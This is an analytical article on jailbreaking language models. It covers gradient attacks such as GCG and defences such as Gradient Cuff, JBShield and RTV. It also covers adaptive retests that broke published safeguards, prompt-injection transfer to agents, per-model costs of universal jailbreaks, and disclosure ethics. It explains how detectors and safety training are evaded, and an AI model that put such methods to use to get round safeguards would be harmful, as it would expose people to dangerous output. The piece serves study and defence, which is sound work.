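| Model | Jailbreaks refused: first check → both | Harmless requests refused: first check → both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% → 88.3% | 1.2% → 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% → 74.3% | 0.8% → 3.4% |

The gradient check made much more difference on Vicuna, which had weaker refusals to begin with. Some other defences refused far more harmless requests. Safe-Decoding stopped 88.0% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna but refused 28.0% of the harmless requests, and Erase-Check refused nearly all of the harmless requests. Hu and colleagues used only 100 harmless requests, so the difference between 2.2% and 3.4% is about one request.

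Gradient Cuff also needs extra computation. It can require 110 answers for a single prompt, ten to the original and ten to each of ten altered versions. Processing many answers at once reduces the delay, and Hu and colleagues report a case in which ten times as many answers took 1.3 times as long.

### Detectors that read hidden states

JBShield examines the model's hidden states instead of its answers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the detector compares them with two directions calculated from examples, much as other researchers calculate a refusal direction. One direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores above a threshold on both. A plain harmful request should score highly only on the first, so the detector leaves it for the model to refuse.

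A second component changes the hidden states to strengthen the signal of harm and weaken the signal of a jailbreak, so that the model is more likely to refuse on its own.

In Derya and Sunar's comparison, JBShield detected between 77% and 100% of the prompts from nine known kinds of jailbreak, including 98% of those from GCG. It needs about 30 examples of each kind beforehand and assumes the defender knows which kind to expect. The comparison does not report how often JBShield wrongly flags harmless prompts, so it does not show how the defence would affect ordinary users. JBShield's creators had also reported that, in their own tests, a version of GCG adapted to their defence never succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

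### Training on embedding attacks

Adversarial training of language models follows Mądry and colleagues' formulation for image classifiers, which makes the attack part of the training. Running GCG during training, as the earlier method R2D2 did, takes a lot of computation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with a search over embeddings, which may move each token's embedding only a short distance. By their count of forward and backward passes, the whole training process cost 299 times less than R2D2. One of their two methods minimises

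loss = −log p(refusal) + log p(harmful answer) − log p(useful answer)

The first two terms use a harmful request whose embeddings the attack has altered, and the third uses an ordinary request with a good answer.

Suppose that under attack the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer a probability of 0.5. The first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69, or 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the total falls to −4.50. Making the harmful answer a hundred times less likely again would lower the total to about −9.1, although the model's behaviour would hardly change. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs that remove most of the reward for going further. A model that refused everything would also get a very low total on the first two terms, and the third term is meant to prevent this.

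Resisting small changes to embeddings does not guarantee that a model will resist text attacks. A GCG suffix adds whole new tokens, which the training attack never does. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the resistance carried over by running GCG and two other text attacks on five open-weight models with two to seven billion weights. Resistance improved greatly, with the trained models resisting up to 100% of attacks, but the tests used only 40 harmful requests. A model on which an attack really succeeds 7% of the time would still resist all 40 in about one test out of 18.

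Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had measured false refusals. Earlier tests of safety put each request in the model's chat format, with markers showing who is speaking, but tests of usefulness often left the markers out. A model could learn to refuse almost anything in the chat format and still do well on both. When they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones and used the chat format, the R2D2 model often refused them, while their own models refused substantially fewer.

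### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

When a gradient search fails to defeat a defence, the search may have been run badly. Circuit Breakers is a training method meant to disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, and its creators tested it with an attack on embeddings. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler later changed that attack in three ways and succeeded on every request against both released models. The models had not changed, so the earlier result depended on how the attack was run.

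A defence can also make the gradient useless without removing the weakness. In the single-weight model from the first section, the weight is 2, the target output is 6 and the input x must lie between 0 and 2, so the loss is (2x − 6)². Suppose a defence rounds x to the nearest whole number before the model uses it. The loss is then 16 for every x between 0.5 and 1.5, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves from x = 1. But x = 2 still gives a loss of 4, as it did without the defence, and anyone who tried a few values between 0 and 2 would find it.

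Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and warned that it gives a false sense of security. Flat losses can also arise by accident, as they probably did when Saglam and Kalogerias reversed their search.

An attack can also fail because it was designed without the defence in mind, so Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to Gradient Cuff. Adapting GCG barely changed the refusal rate on Vicuna, which went from 89.2% to 88.0%. Adapting PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's answers, lowered the refusal rate from 69.4% to 35.6%. If they had adapted only GCG, the gradient attack, Gradient Cuff would have looked much more robust than it was.

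### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document or web page diverts the model from the user's task. They chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and gave their attacks a large amount of computation. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates close to zero.

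| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | 96% with gradients, 98% without |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

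The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Each is better compared with earlier results for the same defence. MetaSecAlign, for instance, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

The researchers used gradient search on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, whose protective instruction was itself found by gradient search. The other 11 failed against methods that do not use gradients. Testing a defence only with GCG therefore leaves out the attacks most likely to break it.

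More than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes did better than automated search, and together they broke the defences in every scenario. The best automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of these scenarios. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it is weak evidence of how a single expert would do.

In the retest, the researchers also checked successful attacks by hand to rule out false successes. In one case, an automated attacker had learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

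### JBShield retested and rebuilt

Derya and Sunar re-examined JBShield in May 2026. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests and gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. They used an automatic judge from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, to identify unsafe answers.

Ordinary GCG did not get past JBShield, and at most 6.1% of the suffixes from the first adaptive search succeeded. A later version of the search succeeded with 53.4% of its suffixes, or 30.7% when JBShield also altered the hidden states. Researchers who stopped after the first adaptive search could have reported that the defence held.

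These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. The final search produced 88 suffixes and succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. An intermediate version produced 94 suffixes, of which 50% worked, so it also succeeded on 47 requests. The final attack's percentage is higher only because it produced fewer suffixes. Both results are very different from the original report of no successes.

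The weakness persisted when Derya and Sunar recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind. They reran the attack after each recalibration, and it succeeded with 43.6% to 64.1% of the suffixes.

They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. The attack had left hidden states that did not fit together across layers in the way they do for ordinary prompts, and RTV looks for this kind of mismatch. It measures how closely the hidden state matches the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the whole set is:

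d = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, and μ is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts. Σ describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The result, d, is the Mahalanobis distance.

Mahalanobis distance can reveal an unusual combination of numbers that checking each number separately would miss. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average on a graph, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 and the second about 4.5, because one number is rarely high while the other is low.

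RTV measures how far a prompt is from typical harmless prompts and from typical harmful ones, and flags it if it is far from both. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. With a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts that the earlier attack had produced. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 81% of them.

RTV was worse than JBShield at detecting some familiar attacks. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with JBShield's 98%, and 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, compared with 77%. Attackers who knew exactly how RTV worked succeeded on at most 7% of 100 requests, after about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield needed. Most of their searches ran close to the limit, so longer searches might succeed more often. But the successful searches usually finished early, which suggests that extra time with the same method would not help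 much.

The 7% comes from one model and from attacks designed by the people who built the defence. Attacks on JBShield also had a very low success rate until someone other than its builders attacked it. Derya and Sunar note that earlier attacks on embeddings bypassed other detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, and they leave testing RTV against such attacks to future work.

### Hiding a trait behind a token nobody can type

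Gradient search can also help developers check whether inputs can still trigger an unwanted behaviour they tried to prevent. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used it this way to test a method of training on imperfect data.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting reduces this by preceding each bad example with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and misbehaves less when the instruction is absent. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude models. The technique's weakness is that the instruction is ordinary English, so a user can type it and bring the behaviour back.

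To solve this, they replace the instruction with a new token. They add the token to the vocabulary and adjust only its embeddings until the model can use it as a name for the trait. Like earlier attacks, this method searches over embeddings, but it produces a label. They then train the model on the reckless examples, labelled with the token, and delete the token's embeddings, after which nothing a user types can produce the token.

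For comparison, they trained other models on the same examples with an English label. When someone typed that label, the Qwen model trained with it on sports advice gave misaligned answers 27.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model trained with the new token. On sports and finance, none of 21 handwritten prompts raised the danger of the new-token models' advice more than 0.02 above that of the original models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

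The training answers also contained useful historical background, which the models were supposed to learn. The drawback of the new-token version of OLMo was that it included this background in only 26.5% of its finance answers, compared with 53.3% for the English-label version.

The trait is still in the model. When Africa and Holmes restored the token, the reckless advice returned. The protection depends on whether another input can have the same effect, and they used GCG to look for one.

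### What the search found on three models

The researchers ran the search on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with about 30 billion weights each, and allowed only text that a person could type. For each model and topic, they searched separately against the original model, the English-label version and the new-token version. Each version then answered 50 requests four times under each of the three resulting prompts. The table gives the highest share of answers that a judge rated as both dangerous and believable.

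| Topic and model | Original model | English label | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Sports, Gemma | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Sports, OLMo | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance, Qwen | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Finance, Gemma | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Finance, OLMo | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The original model shows how much bad advice a prompt can draw out without reckless training. The English-label version shows whether the search can bring back a trait known to be recoverable. If the search failed on that version too, its failure on the new-token version would mean little.

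On Gemma, the trait came back almost as strongly with the new token as with the English label, and on OLMo it came back about half as strongly. The search found prompts that ask outright for bad advice, mixed with unreadable text. These prompts did not bring the models' hidden states any closer to those the deleted token produces, so the search had not found a substitute for the token. On Gemma, prompts optimised against the English-label version also worked on the new-token version, so an attacker might not need the protected model's weights.

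The search found no such route on Qwen, but the evidence is stronger for finance than for sports. For finance, the search raised the English-label version to 69.0% while the new-token version stayed at 5.5%, close to the original model. This is good evidence that the new token made the trait harder to reach. For sports, the English-label version reached only 21.5%, not far above the original model's 15.0%, so the search may have been too weak to show much about the new token. Africa and Holmes ran their own similar check, which the search passed in four of the six combinations of model and topic.

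The conclusion that the trait returned on Gemma depends on counting only believable answers, which Africa and Holmes decided to do after seeing the results of the search. By the judge's average danger rating alone, the original Gemma model looked worse on sports than either trained version, at 0.94 compared with 0.86 and 0.75, because it gave dangerous advice that few people would take seriously. The Qwen result does not depend on this choice, since the new-token version also had the lowest danger rating on both topics.

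All these results come from one training run per version and one main judge. In the Qwen finance test, this search with this amount of computation did not find a typed prompt that restored the trait, but such a prompt may still exist. A different approach, GRAFT, deletes the part of the model that learned from the bad examples instead of hiding the trait. With prompts found by gradient search, at most 2.5% of its answers were both dangerous and believable on any of the three models. But the Gemma version trained on sports kept the historical background in only 12.7% of its answers, compared with 89.2% for the new-token version.

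### What a claim of robustness has to report

A success rate of zero is meaningful only if readers know what the attacker could do. A credible report states whether the attacker had the model's weights, could compute gradients through both the defence and the model, and knew how the defence worked. It also gives the search budget, preferably as the number of times the search ran the model, and shows whether successes were still increasing when the search stopped. Running the same search on a model with a known weakness helps show that the budget was large enough.

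The tests should include attacks adapted to the defence and some attacks that do not use gradients. Ideally, people who did not build the defence would run the tests. Testers should name the judge, report how often it agrees with human readers, and count every request, including those for which the search produced nothing.

False refusals need the same care, because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches every jailbreak but also flags 5% of harmless requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would flag about 51, of which about 50 would be harmless. Testing on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones shows whether the defence detects harm or only a style of writing.

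Results from small samples need a range as well as a percentage. If an attack succeeds in 7 of 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, even if the requests are a fair sample. This range covers only chance variation in that one test. It does not account for a better attack, which raised the number of successes against JBShield from 6 to 47.

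## Deployed systems whose gradients are hidden

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so outsiders have only black-box access and cannot compute gradients by backpropagation. They usually cannot compute the loss either, because it depends on the probability the model gives to a particular reply, and only some services report token probabilities. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) calls gradient attacks infeasible against such closed models. Saglam and Kalogerias's method of estimating the gradient from answers does not solve the problem, because it makes small changes to embeddings and a chat service accepts only text.

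### What a substitute model supplies

The alternative is to search with the gradient of a different, open-weight model and rely on the resulting inputs transferring to the deployed system.

In the earlier four-word example, A, B, C and D had the values 0, 1, 2 and −1. Suppose the loss is (z − 1)² on the substitute and (z − 3)² on the closed model. Starting from A, a search on the substitute chooses B, which lowers the closed model's loss from 9 to 4. C would lower it to 1, but the search cannot find this improvement because it uses only the substitute's loss, which is already zero at B. An attacker misses less of the possible improvement when the two losses agree more closely.

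Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect with GCG. Success against closed models first rose as the loss on the open models fell. Later the loss levelled off and success began to decline, probably because the suffix was becoming too specific to the models used to find it.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on five commercial models with 388 new requests. Their introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results differ somewhat from these figures, and success rates depended heavily on the model and the number of attempts.

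| Model | Request alone | Best of three suffixes | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures count a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked on it. PaLM-2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt, so its 66% is not comparable with the others. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is eight requests out of 388, while the attack succeeded on nearly half of the requests to the older Claude 1. Safety training may not fully explain Claude 2's result, because Claude's chat website appeared to run a filter that stopped some prompts before they reached the model.

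These models are now several generations old. The results showed that a string found on small open models could work on a commercial system, but the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Did training on ChatGPT's answers help?

Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's answers is a form of distillation. Researchers had found that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models, so Zou and colleagues conjectured that this was why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. They suggested testing this by distilling other commercial models.

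They began this work by optimising suffixes on open models trained on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models, but the average cannot show whether the improvement was on Claude in particular, as the conjecture would predict.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a more direct test on open-weight models. They first measured how similarly 20 models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states in each model, then compared the lists. If one model's list is A, B and C and another's is B, C and D, the lists share two of four distinct entries, so their similarity is 0.5.

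Angell and colleagues then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so similarity was not necessary for transfer. To find out whether similarity causes transfer, they trained three source models on a target model's answers to harmless requests. This made the source models more like the target, and their jailbreaks then worked better on it. The training included none of the target's answers to harmful requests, so the source models had not simply copied its failures.

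That supports the conjecture about Vicuna, although the targets were open models from a later generation. The results in *TAO-Attack* (2026) are also consistent with it, since a suffix optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. But GPT-3.5 may simply be easier to attack, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

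Similarity between models only partly explains why suffixes transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that transfer correlates with how strongly the request without the suffix activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the hidden state away from that direction, and how far it moves the state in unrelated directions. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly.

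### Later failures to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the 2023 procedure and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was inconsistent, and worst for those whose safety training had used people's or models' preferences between answers. On three of these, harmful answers were no more frequent with the suffixes than without them. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2.

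In some of those failures, the suffix had not worked even on the models it was optimised on. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both sizes of Llama 2, and two of them produced no harmful answers from either model. The researchers claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. They also put little weight on results from closed models, because a company may have blocked known suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders cannot see its filters or standing instructions.

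Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer only with strings that had worked on the source model, which avoided the problem of failed searches. They used prompt injections to attack agents, models that can take actions such as sending email, and counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, either for one task at a time or for many tasks together.

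| Target model | String for one task | String for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings kept roughly half their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but almost none on three of the four closed models. This fits the idea that transfer depends on similarity, but the test used only 20 pairs of tasks and a single small source model, and other sources might have done better. *SALSA* (2026) reports that one method's success against GPT-4o depended strongly on which open models supplied its suffixes. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that suffixes optimised on a public model failed even on a copy of that model given a little extra training.

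Hofer and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing from the work on predicted gradients. They replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with a random one but still tested each candidate against the true loss. On two groups of tasks with Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the ordinary version about 25%. In this setting the gradient added little, and most of the benefit came from measuring the loss, which a closed service that reports no probabilities also hides.

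Some attacks need only a model's answers, which a deployed system cannot hide. When Hofer and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the injection in response to GPT-5's behaviour, 4.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with under 1% for transferred GCG strings. At least one of four runs succeeded on 30% of the task pairs.

### Layered safeguards

A company that hosts a model can also use separate programs to screen prompts, monitor the model's written reasoning or hidden states, and check answers before users see them. These programs add to the protection from the model's own training to refuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out, so that only the training remains.

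Suppose a jailbreak has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers. If the chances are independent, it gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the same disguise works on every layer, it may still succeed 10% of the time, so layers help most when they fail on different prompts. Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. Three layers that each block 1% of these requests may together block about 3%.

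A separate filter may stop an optimised suffix, because the search that produced the suffix lowered only the language model's loss, which does not reward getting past the filter. If the model complies, its answer is ordinary text, which an output filter can judge without recognising the suffix. Zou and colleagues were sceptical of such filters, because in research on images attackers had always managed to fool the detector and the classifier together. But this is harder for an attacker who cannot compute gradients for the filter or see which layer stopped a prompt.

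Turbal and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that attacks on language models have had limited practical impact despite extensive research. In GCG's case, they attributed this to the unnatural text of its suffixes, which existing defences easily detect. They were proposing an alternative that produces readable prompts, so they had a reason to stress this weakness. Hu and colleagues' tests of a perplexity filter independently support the claim that GCG's suffixes are easy to detect. The broader claim about practical impact would need evidence of what attackers use, which a benchmark cannot provide. If readable optimised prompts work as well as Turbal and colleagues report, the ease of detecting GCG's suffixes will become less reassuring.

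### FAR.AI's search for reusable jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of deployed safeguards, but it does not use gradient search. The study, conducted for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested leading closed models in June and July 2026 against combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. It excluded GCG and other methods that adapt a prompt through repeated tests on a model, because running these across the whole study would have cost too much.

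The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random by a program and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

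| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. Timm and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards that some companies already run and others could copy. Improvement was uneven even within one company. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas.

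Automatic judges scored the answers. On 600 examples that people had also labelled, the judges wrongly marked 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If each request had one scored answer and the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. This matters most where the count is zero, because some of those jailbreaks may have come close to the threshold.

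### What the dollar figures measure

The average cost of a random search is roughly the cost of testing one combination divided by the share of combinations that work. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each success cost $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, so each test cost about $4 and $5 respectively. These per-test costs are approximate because FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for near-duplicates.

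When no combination works, the test can give only a minimum cost. A result of zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4%, or one in 260. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the minimum at $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure depends partly on how many combinations the researchers tried, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it even though the models were no safer.

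The cost also depends on the searcher's skill. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, so someone equally skilled would need only one or two attempts on average. The dollar figures leave out the value of that skill. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the figures also exclude attacks outside the collection, such as a suffix transferred from an open model.

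Cost is still more informative than a success rate for comparing deployed systems, because it accounts for how many attempts an attacker needs and for the attacker's ability to choose a target. A group that only wants a harmful answer can skip the models that cost more than $14,000 to break and use one that costs $58 to break, if that model is capable enough.

### Vassilev's proof

No amount of testing can show that a model resists every prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails could make a model do so. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

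The proof first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding harmless text to one produces another. For any large number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker, a program that verifies proofs about prompts, could confirm the statement for one prompt. Another program could go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt. This search program has to contain the number n, but the rest of it stays the same length however large n is. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 50,000. A program of about 50,000 bits would then print a prompt that supposedly needs more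 than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which goes further than the theorem. The theorem is about proving how long a program must be, and a filter can block a prompt without proving that. For example, no adversarial prompt can evade a finite rule that blocks every prompt or accepts only a hundred approved questions. The conclusion therefore needs another assumption, such as that the system has to accept nearly anything people write. It is plausible for such systems, but mainly for other reasons, including the ambiguity of language, which Vassilev also discusses, and the failure of the 12 defences retested in 2025.

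Even if every useful system has a prompt that defeats it, that prompt may be easy or practically impossible to find. Suppose that exactly one string of 20 tokens defeats a model with a vocabulary of 30,000. There are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible strings of that length, so nobody could find it by guessing. On Grok 4.5, by contrast, one random combination in 16 worked. A gradient or a good substitute could make the rare string easier to find, but the proof that such prompts exist provides neither.

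Vassilev makes the same point, noting that the proof doesn't show how to find an attack. In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can afford. A minimum cost of $14,000 might deter a curious individual but not a well-funded group. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who gets a copy can use it without paying for the search, until the company blocks it.

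## What attack papers have published and withheld

Jailbreaks are easy to copy, so researchers who find one, or who invent a search method that could find many more, must decide how much to publish. They often compromise by publishing the method and withholding at least some of the strings it produced.

### The 2023 release

Zou and colleagues gave preliminary results on the greedy coordinate gradient attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing the paper and the code for running the search. They cut detailed dangerous instructions from the harmful answers they quoted. On their website, they showed only examples they considered too vague or indirect to do much harm.

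"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" acknowledges in its ethics section that the work could help people obtain harmful content from public models. It argues for full disclosure because the techniques were easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would eventually have found them. The researchers thought the attack would add little harm at first because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They expected the risk to grow as people gave language models more autonomy, and they hoped that publication would make the dangers clearer.

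Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier in the week of publication. A few days may be enough to block particular strings, but not to retrain a model and test the result. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and had more work to do. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure and was working to make its models more robust. A Google spokesman said the company would keep improving the guardrails in its chatbot, Bard. None of these replies described a specific fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the companies had taken preliminary measures, but nobody knew of a robust defence.

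The researchers held back some suffixes to limit misuse, according to Metz. This gave little protection, because anyone with suitable hardware could find more with the released code. Metz's newspaper article also printed one, so the suffix reached many people who would never read a machine learning paper.

### Decisions since then

Ciosek and colleagues attacked only open-weight models, so warning the developers in advance could not have protected copies that people had already downloaded. Their ethics statement does not mention any warning. In it, they acknowledge that predicted gradients reduce the computation needed both to search for harmful outputs and to run authorised tests. They defend publication by pointing out that the attack's objectives already existed, and say they intend the release to support reproducible safety research.

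Reproducibility is a good reason for the release, because other researchers need the details of the method to run the missing comparison with a random shortlist. The immediate help to attackers also appears modest, since the faster version of GCG only about doubled successes per second. But the ethics statement gives only the purpose of the release and doesn't assess whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

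FAR.AI was more restrictive with its 2026 study of deployed models. Timm and colleagues published the results and described the general techniques, but removed operational details that might help someone misuse a model. Before public release, they gave frontier companies an unredacted version so the companies could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the same version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

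FAR.AI published the names of the weakest models and the estimated cost of breaking them, so attackers know where to start. It hopes that public comparison will push developers to improve, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that defences already exist for every weakness the study found. The ranking helps both attackers and defenders, but it will become less useful to attackers if the companies with weaker models adopt those defences.

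Advance notice worked better when FAR.AI tested GPT-5, because OpenAI could respond before outside attackers had access to the model. According to the organisation's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its testers bypassed all of the model's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI mitigated the flaw before deployment. FAR.AI planned to publish more after a disclosure period.

Two other papers from 2026 withhold attack prompts but differ in what else they release. *REPRO* (2026) includes the code for its automated prompt optimiser, so readers can generate attacks for any model they choose. Its researchers argue that the test requests and strategies were already public, but they call their decision "an ongoing judgment rather than a settled one". They intend to notify companies in future when they find new kinds of attack, which suggests they did not do so this time.

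*ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but did not notify the companies, on the grounds that the successful prompts used well-known kinds of framing, such as an academic context. It withholds the exact prompts because they might help attackers. The second reason weakens the first, because if the exact wording is useful enough to attackers to withhold, the companies could probably have used it to test their safeguards.

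| Work | Published | Withheld | Developers told first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Method, code, some suffixes | Other suffixes, dangerous parts of answers | Yes, days before |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Method and settings | Nothing stated | Not mentioned |
| Timm and colleagues | Results by model, general techniques | Operational details | Yes |
| *REPRO* | Code, strategies, starting prompts | Full collection of attacks | Apparently not |
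| *ADVERSA* | General kinds of framing | Exact prompts, details of two test objectives | No |

### When publication favours defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list factors that determine whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders more if they did not already have the knowledge, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute.

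Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want harmful answers from a model. Twenty could invent a gradient search themselves, 100 could build one after reading a paper, 400 could run published code, and 900 could paste in a working attack string. Publishing the paper would give the attack to 80 more people, releasing the code to another 300, and releasing a string to another 500.

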